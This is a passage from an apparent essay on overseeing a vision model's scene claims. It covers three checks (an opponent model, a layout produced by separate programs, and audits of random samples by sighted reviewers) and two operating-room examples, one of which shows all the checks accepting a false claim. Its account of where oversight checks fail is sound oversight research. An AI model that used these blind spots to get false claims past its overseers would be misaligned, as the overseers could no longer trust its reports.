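An opponent can catch an omitted dog or a film crew reflected in a window. It will miss whatever both models overlook, and shared oversights are more likely if the models come from the same developer or learned from similar data. An opponent that has to object to every claim will also raise weak objections to true ones, so the overseer should let it agree, as the critics could in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. This test has the most direct experimental support of the seven, but none of the experiments measured its effect on claims about scenes.

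#### 6. Request the layout as text

Separate programs can outline the regions of an image and estimate their distance from the camera. The overseer could then read that the floor covers 30% of the image, that the lamp is above the table and about as far from the camera, and that tall shelves fill the background. These details would reveal that the lamp is stored against a warehouse wall, which its bounding box alone might not.

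The programs can make mistakes, but because they are separate, the first model can't adjust the layout to fit its claim. Using layout to test a claim is a proposal, and it seems most promising for outdoor scenes, since many kinds of room share a layout.

#### 7. Have sighted reviewers audit a random sample

For a sample of claims, a reviewer looks at the whole image and names the scene before seeing the model's claim or list. This catches errors that pass every other test because all the models share them, and it shows how often the earlier tests fail. It can correct only the claims in the sample.

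Small samples easily miss uncommon errors. If 2% of accepted claims are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no errors. A sample of 150 reduces this to about 5%. The overseer may also want sighted reviewers to check every high-stakes claim, just as blind people often ask a sighted person to check their medication. The overseer should count those cases separately because they aren't a random sample.

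Privacy can prevent reviewers from seeing the image. The overseer could then audit similar images whose subjects have agreed to a review, although the resulting track record might not apply to the private images.

### The tests applied to an operating room

Suppose a model labels a photograph "operating room" and lists a surgical lamp, an operating table, an anaesthesia machine and sterile drapes. The photograph shows a veterinary theatre, with a dog almost entirely under the drapes.

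1. The second model correctly names all four crops.
2. The overseer asks about four random cells, which turn out to contain wall, floor, part of a cupboard and more drapes.
3. The first model names a veterinary theatre as the nearest rival and says that a patient's arm with a drip excludes it. It draws a box around the arm. The second model, which knows nothing about the claim, describes the crop as "a shaved animal leg with a tube taped to it".

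The overseer rejects the claim without needing the other four tests. The original list was accurate, so checking its crops could not have revealed the error. The overseer found the error by asking for a stronger cue and then checking that cue independently.

Now suppose that the photograph shows a simulation suite, where a lifelike mannequin lies under the drapes with a drip in its arm.

1. The second model names every crop correctly, except that it describes the mannequin's arm as a person's.
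2. The random cells contain nothing unusual.
3. The model again names a veterinary theatre as the nearest rival, and the arm seems to exclude it. When the overseer suggests a simulation suite, the model replies that no trainees or observation window are visible, which is true.
4. None of the expected equipment is absent.
5. The opponent points out that the patient's face is covered, but this is common in real operations.
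6. The layout is that of an operating room, because the designers of the suite copied one.
7. The photograph happens to be in the audit sample, and the sighted reviewer also calls it an operating room.

The overseer accepts a false claim. Under the assumed figures, the arm and the other four cues leave about a 2% chance that the room is not an operating room, and the simulation suite accounts for roughly four-fifths of that chance. As with a staged protest, more questions about the image are unlikely to help. The overseer would have to ask who took the photograph and where, and check the answer against the hospital's room records.
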